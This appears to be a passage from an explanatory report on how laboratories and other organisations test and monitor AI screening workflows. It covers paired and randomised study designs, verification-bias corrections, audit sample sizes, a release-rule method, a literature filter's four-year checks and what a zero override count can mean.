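A laboratory can suspend a faulty screen only if somebody notices the fault, and the most harmful faults affect items that nobody looks at. A good test therefore covers cleared items as well as flagged ones, and continues while the workflow is in use. Checking cleared items can take more reading than people expect. In the earlier hypothetical batch, the screen cleared 8,830 items, including 10 positive items. If experts re-read a random tenth of the cleared items, they would miss all 10 positive items about a third of the time.

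An evaluator has to test the people and the software together, because the screen's accuracy alone doesn't determine how well the workflow performs. In that batch, the screen and the checker together caught about 90% of the positives. If the checker had confirmed only 80% of the flagged positives instead of 95%, perhaps because of a heavier workload, the workflow would have caught 76% with the same software.

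### What each study design can establish

| Design | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods on the same items | Which method catches more, and on which items | How either method affects later care or grades |
| Random allocation | Whether the new workflow causes different results, times or outcomes | What the other method would have said about a particular item |
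| Before and after | Whether results or times changed | What caused the change |
| Silent running beside the old process | How the screen scores current, real items | How people respond to its flags |

Testing the same items with both methods is usually the most efficient way to compare their accuracy. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* favors this paired design over separate groups because it reduces variability. Neither method can look better just because it received easier cases. Most items will get the same result from both methods, so experts can concentrate on the disagreements. *Comparing diagnostic tests and biomarkers* applies this idea to patients whose two tests conflict. In one example, giving everyone both tests made the trial nearly four times as efficient as a conventional one. Designs that give the second test to only a small fraction of people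 need about twice as many participants, according to *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests*.

The disagreements between the two methods show which one catches more positives, as they did in the Manchester smear trial, but not how many both miss. *Bias in trials comparing paired continuous tests* warns that a paired trial can favour the wrong test if people with normal results on both tests get a weaker check for disease than everyone else.

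Random allocation is better for testing whether a workflow changes what happens to people. According to *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs*, it may also be the only way to judge a test's clinical value when no good reference standard exists, because researchers can compare patients' health instead. A laboratory could randomly assign each slide to the old process or the new one. But if the same staff work in both, habits from one may affect their work in the other. Randomising whole days or teams reduces this problem but needs more slides.

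A before-and-after comparison takes little effort, and most laboratories already have the data. Its weakness, as at ProPath, is that other things may change at the same time. Several months of figures from before and after the change would at least show whether results were already improving.

In silent running, or shadow mode, the software scores real items but staff don't see the scores. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British project that began this way, so the AI could neither delay a patient's care nor influence a radiologist. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* adds that silent running exposes the software to the real mix of cases and equipment, which old data may not reflect. Because staff still process everything, they can also catch items that the software would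 have wrongly cleared, as the Çanakkale specialists did with potassium.

Nobody acts on the AI's flags in a silent trial, so it can't measure overrides, automation bias or time saved. *AI as an intervention* treats silent trials as a step towards live studies, especially randomised ones, that measure patients' outcomes. There is also no standard way to run silent trials. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, cites work that found no formal guidance and wide variation in terms and reporting.

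### When only flagged items get a true answer

If doctors biopsy only patients whose scans look abnormal, every cancer they find will be in a patient with an abnormal scan. The scan will then appear to have 100% sensitivity, however many cancers it misses. This is an extreme case of verification bias, which arises when the result of the test under study affects how likely an item is to have its true status checked.

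Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients in which doctors also biopsy a few people with normal scans:

| Scan result | All patients | Biopsied | Disease found | Estimated disease in all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

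Among biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, for a sensitivity of 91%. But the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans stand for 400, so each of the five misses counts ten times. In a two-stage workflow, the same correction is:

Corrected sensitivity = F / (F + C × m/n)

Estimated sensitivity is F / (F + C × m/n), where F is the estimated number of positives among all flagged items, C is the number of cleared items, n is the number of cleared items that people checked, and m is the number of positives they found in that check. Here sensitivity falls to 67 / (67 + 400 × 5/40), or 57%, while specificity rises from 58% to 91%.

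The correction assumes that the checked items are typical of all items with the same screening result. If doctors chose the 40 patients because they had symptoms, weighting them up would overestimate the number of missed cases. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) therefore recommends giving the reference test to a random share of people with negative results.

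In their data from a prostate-cancer study, 403 men had a blood test, an MRI scan and an ultrasound, and the operators of each test did not know the other results. All three tests were negative in 221 men, but only one of those men had a biopsy. The standard correction would use his result for all 221. The correction hardly changed the estimated sensitivities, but that is little reassurance when it relies on one biopsy for this group.

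Even a random sample gives an unstable estimate of sensitivity if it contains few misses. In Cronin and Vickers' example, finding one diseased patient instead of five among the 40 raises the corrected sensitivity from 57% to 87%, and finding none raises it to 100%. They also re-examined a study of self-collected swabs for cervical screening that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. The study had found no false negatives among the women it verified, and a single one would have lowered the figure to 70%.

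This bias has often gone unnoticed. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals. A laboratory that calculates sensitivity using only its flagged items would make the same mistake.

### When the reference standard is doubtful

The correction also assumes that experts can recognise a true positive. *Operative Indications for Lateral Compression Type 1 Pelvic Ring Injuries* (Lee and Song, 2026) reviews how surgeons decide whether to operate on a common pelvic fracture. It cites a survey in which 111 surgeons judged the same 27 cases. Their agreement on whether to operate had a kappa of only 0.39, and they reached substantial agreement on just nine cases. If an evaluator compared an AI screen with one of these surgeons, the screen's apparent accuracy would depend heavily on which surgeon was chosen.

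A reference standard can also be influenced by the measure it is supposed to test. Lee and Song describe a study of 28 patients first treated without surgery, in which a shift of 10 mm between the bones on an X-ray best predicted who would need an operation later. But the surgeons already used 10 mm as a guide, so they were less likely to offer a later operation to patients below it. The same problem arises if experts see the AI's score before deciding on the right answer.

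At least two experts should judge each test item separately, without seeing the AI's output, and a third should settle disagreements. The evaluator should report how often the experts disagreed and include unresolved items in the total. Leaving those out makes the workflow look more accurate than it will be in use.

### How much an audit can find

In a random 10% audit, each of the 10 missed positives has a 90% chance of staying outside the sample. The chance that perfect auditors find none of them is therefore 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If auditors recognise only 95% of the positives they see, the chance rises to about 37%.

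To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 10, auditors would have to re-read about 26% of the cleared items, or 2,290. That is nearly twice the 1,170 flagged items the checker reads in the batch.

An audit that finds no misses still gives an upper limit on the miss rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no misses in n random items is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, known as the rule of three. After a clean audit of 883 items, the 95% upper limit is 3/883, or 0.34%. Across 8,830 cleared items, that allows for up to 30 missed positives, so the screen's sensitivity could be as low as 190 out of 220 positives, or 86%.

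The number of audited items matters more than the percentage. Tanabe, Schlenk and colleagues (2025), in *Using digital pathology to standardize and automate histological evaluations of environmental samples*, recommend that an expert review some of the automated results but set no fixed share. They note that reviewing 20% of 100 slides is easy, while even 5% of 100,000 is a heavy burden. But if a review of 20 slides finds no misses, the miss rate could still be as high as about 15%, whereas the same result from 5,000 slides lowers that limit to 0.06%. A small laboratory can combine its audits over many months if the screen, the staff and the mix of samples stay much the same.

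Auditors can also mistake negatives for positives. If they did this with 1% of the negatives, the audit of 883 items would produce about nine false misses and, on average, one real miss. Weighting these up would give an estimate of nearly 100 missed positives instead of 10. Another expert should confirm each apparent miss before anyone uses it to estimate sensitivity.

In a risk-targeted audit, auditors check the items that seem most likely to be wrong, such as those that scored just below the threshold. If the 883 items closest to the threshold contained 6 of the 10 misses, auditors who read them all would find those 6, whereas a random sample of the same size would contain 1 on average. Finding more misses is better for the patients concerned. But auditors could not extrapolate from 6 misses in the riskiest tenth to 60 in the whole batch, and they would overlook a fault that gives blurred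 slides scores far below the threshold.

A laboratory can re-read all the riskiest items and a random 5% of the rest, then count each miss in the random sample as 20. Staff need to record the two groups separately, because mixing them would distort the estimate of total misses. Any rule that combines random and high-risk cases carries this risk, including the American 10% rescreen of cervical smears.

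### Choosing a release rule from pilot tasks

An organisation can also require evidence before it releases any result unread. Cho and Sun described a way to do this in November 2026. The organisation chooses the highest error rate it will accept among released answers, α, and how confident it wants to be, 1 − δ. It also lists candidate rules, each with a threshold and a limit on how many times the AI may revise an answer.

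The AI then works on pilot tasks, with a threshold picked at random for each. When an answer passes, an expert judges whether it is right. For each rule, the method counts the judged answers that the rule would have released (R) and the errors among them (B), and calculates:

p = probability of B or fewer errors in R answers if the true error rate were α

A small p is evidence that the rule's error rate is below the limit, α. Suppose an organisation considers only one rule, sets α at 5% and requires 90% confidence. It could approve the rule after 45 correct answers in a row, since 0.95⁴⁵ is just under 0.1. With one error, it would need 77 answers in total.

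Trying many rules makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck, so the method requires stronger evidence for each. Cho and Sun considered 30 rules in their financial test, and the first to pass would have needed at least 88 answers without an error. The method then picks the approved rule that appears to release the most answers. If no rule passes, people handle everything.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule's true error rate is at most α. This guarantee holds regardless of how the AI works or whether its confidence scores are meaningful.

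The test requires many expert judgments, especially when the error rate is close to the limit. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the error rate and the limit. In one simulation, narrowing the gap from five percentage points to one raised the requirement from 600 judgments to 16,300. Cho and Sun prove that no way of choosing answers for experts to judge can avoid this kind of growth.

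With 1,000 judgments, the financial test approved no rule in 27 of 30 repetitions. With 5,000, it chose the same rule in 29 of 30. That rule released only a quarter of the answers, so evidence about it built up slowly. On a harder set of questions, its error rate was 1.48%, but 800 judgments were never enough to approve it at the 5% limit.

The guarantee holds only if the pilot tasks are independent and resemble the later ones, and if the workflow stays fixed, so a new model version requires a new pilot. An exam board would need to be careful about independence, because a hundred answers to one badly worded question may all go wrong for the same reason.

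The experts' judgments also have to be right. In the financial test, Cho and Sun used benchmark answers and corrected grading in place of live expert judgments, and dropped 377 of 8,872 questions whose answers they couldn't determine reliably. The test shows that the statistics work, but provides less evidence of how experts would handle doubtful answers.

The method limits the error rate among released results but does not guarantee sensitivity, which is another problem for medical laboratories. In the hypothetical batch, only 2% of items are positive. A screen that cleared every item would miss every positive, but its 2% error rate would easily meet a 5% limit. The laboratory would need a much lower limit. To meet a limit of 0.2% with 90% confidence, experts would have to judge at least 1,151 cleared items and find no misses.

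### Four years of checks on a literature filter

*Leveraging AI to Optimize Maintenance of Health Evidence* (Rogers, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes how Health Evidence, a Canadian service that finds and rates research reviews on public health, has monitored its AI screen for several years. Its monthly searches return more than 10,000 references, most of them irrelevant. Since August 2020, a trained model has scored each reference for relevance, and staff read only those that score at least 0.17.

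The team chose this threshold using 72,686 references that people had screened without seeing the scores. Health Evidence had been adding an average of 511 reviews a year, and the team was willing to lose up to five of them, or about 1%. At 0.17, the filter removed 71% of the references and lost seven reviews that belonged in the collection. The team did not count three of these because they concerned COVID-19, which did not exist when people labelled the training data. It added a separate manual search for new topics, which is practical but can begin only after somebody notices that a new topic matters.

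Staff later screened four sets of references by hand to see what the filter would have lost:

| Set | References | Reviews wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|
| Annual searches, 2020 | 9,759 | 0 |
| July 2022 | 4,160 | 1 |
| September 2023 | 4,482 | 0 |
| October 2024 | 5,201 | 0 |

The filter removed 69% to 70% of the references each time. A sudden change in this share would have been an early warning of a different mix of references or a technical fault. Anyone can monitor the share without knowing which references should be removed.

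Rogers and colleagues conclude that the model has kept its performance and doesn't yet need retraining. The checks support this, but less strongly than 23,602 references might suggest, because only the relevant ones can reveal a loss. At 511 reviews a year, three monthly sets would contain about 130 relevant ones. One loss in 130 is compatible with a true loss rate of nearly 4%. The first two sets were also about two years apart, although the later checks came roughly once a year.

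The service estimates that the filter saved 382 hours over three years, assuming that staff can screen 500 references an hour. This estimate leaves out the time spent on training and testing, which Rogers and colleagues say was substantial. At the same speed, reading the references that the filter would have removed from the four sets took about 33 hours. That seems a reasonable amount of time to spend checking whether the filter still works.

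### What zero overrides can mean

Health Evidence had people screen whole sets again. Routinely counting how often the checker overrides the screen takes less work, but a low count is hard to interpret. When Lee and Song used ChatGPT to help select studies for their review of pelvic fractures, it proposed excluding 77 studies based on their abstracts. One of the two authors reviewed all 77 proposals and confirmed every one, so the override count was zero.

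During peer review, the other author checked a random sample of ten excluded abstracts without knowing the original decisions. He would have kept two, and both were eligible. The first author then re-screened the remaining 75 without seeing the AI's proposals or his own earlier decisions, and found four more. Six of the 77 exclusions had been wrong, and the original process had found only 31 of the 37 eligible reports now in the review.

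Before the recheck, zero overrides could have meant either that the AI had made no mistakes or that the reviewer had accepted its mistakes. The same reviewer later found four of the errors, which suggests that the AI's proposals had influenced him, though by then he also knew that there were errors to find.

The recheck was partly lucky, because a random sample of ten from 77 exclusions with six errors would contain none of the errors about 42% of the time. The second author also checked 20 of the studies that the AI had excluded by title and disputed none. By the rule of three, the error rate among title exclusions could still be up to about 15%, and Lee and Song acknowledge that they may have missed reports at that stage.

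An override rate is useful when a laboratory also knows how often the screen was wrong. A low rate is a good sign if blind audits find few errors, but if they find many, the checker is probably passive. The laboratory can test this directly by planting errors, because it knows how many the checker should have rejected. Setting staff a target for overrides would not help, because they could meet it by rejecting correct answers.

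### What to record

Clinical AI Beyond Development found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire AI models in routine use. A laboratory or school can start with a few records, kept separately for each site, software version and relevant group of patients or students:

| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Items received, flagged, cleared and never scored | Items that skipped both stages, or a change in the mix |
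| Cleared items re-read, how staff chose them, and misses found | How much the screen misses |
| Overrides in each direction, and how many were right | Passive or overly suspicious checkers |
| Errors that patients, students or staff reported later | Faults that the audits overlooked |
| Changes to the software, threshold, equipment or instructions | Why the other figures changed |
| All the time people spent | Whether the workflow saves work |

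The laboratory should decide in advance which results would make it lower the threshold, retrain the model or suspend the screen. Otherwise, staff can easily explain away each bad month.

Total human time includes more than the time spent on flagged items. If a full reading takes one minute per item, reading all 10,000 items in the hypothetical batch takes 167 hours. If flagged items are harder and take 90 seconds each, the checker needs 29 hours for them, and a 10% audit of the cleared items adds 15 hours. The apparent saving is 123 hours, but the laboratory still has to subtract the time for scanning, choosing the threshold, training staff, investigating misses, correcting results and answering complaints. A school would also have to subtract the hours teachers spend on appeals.
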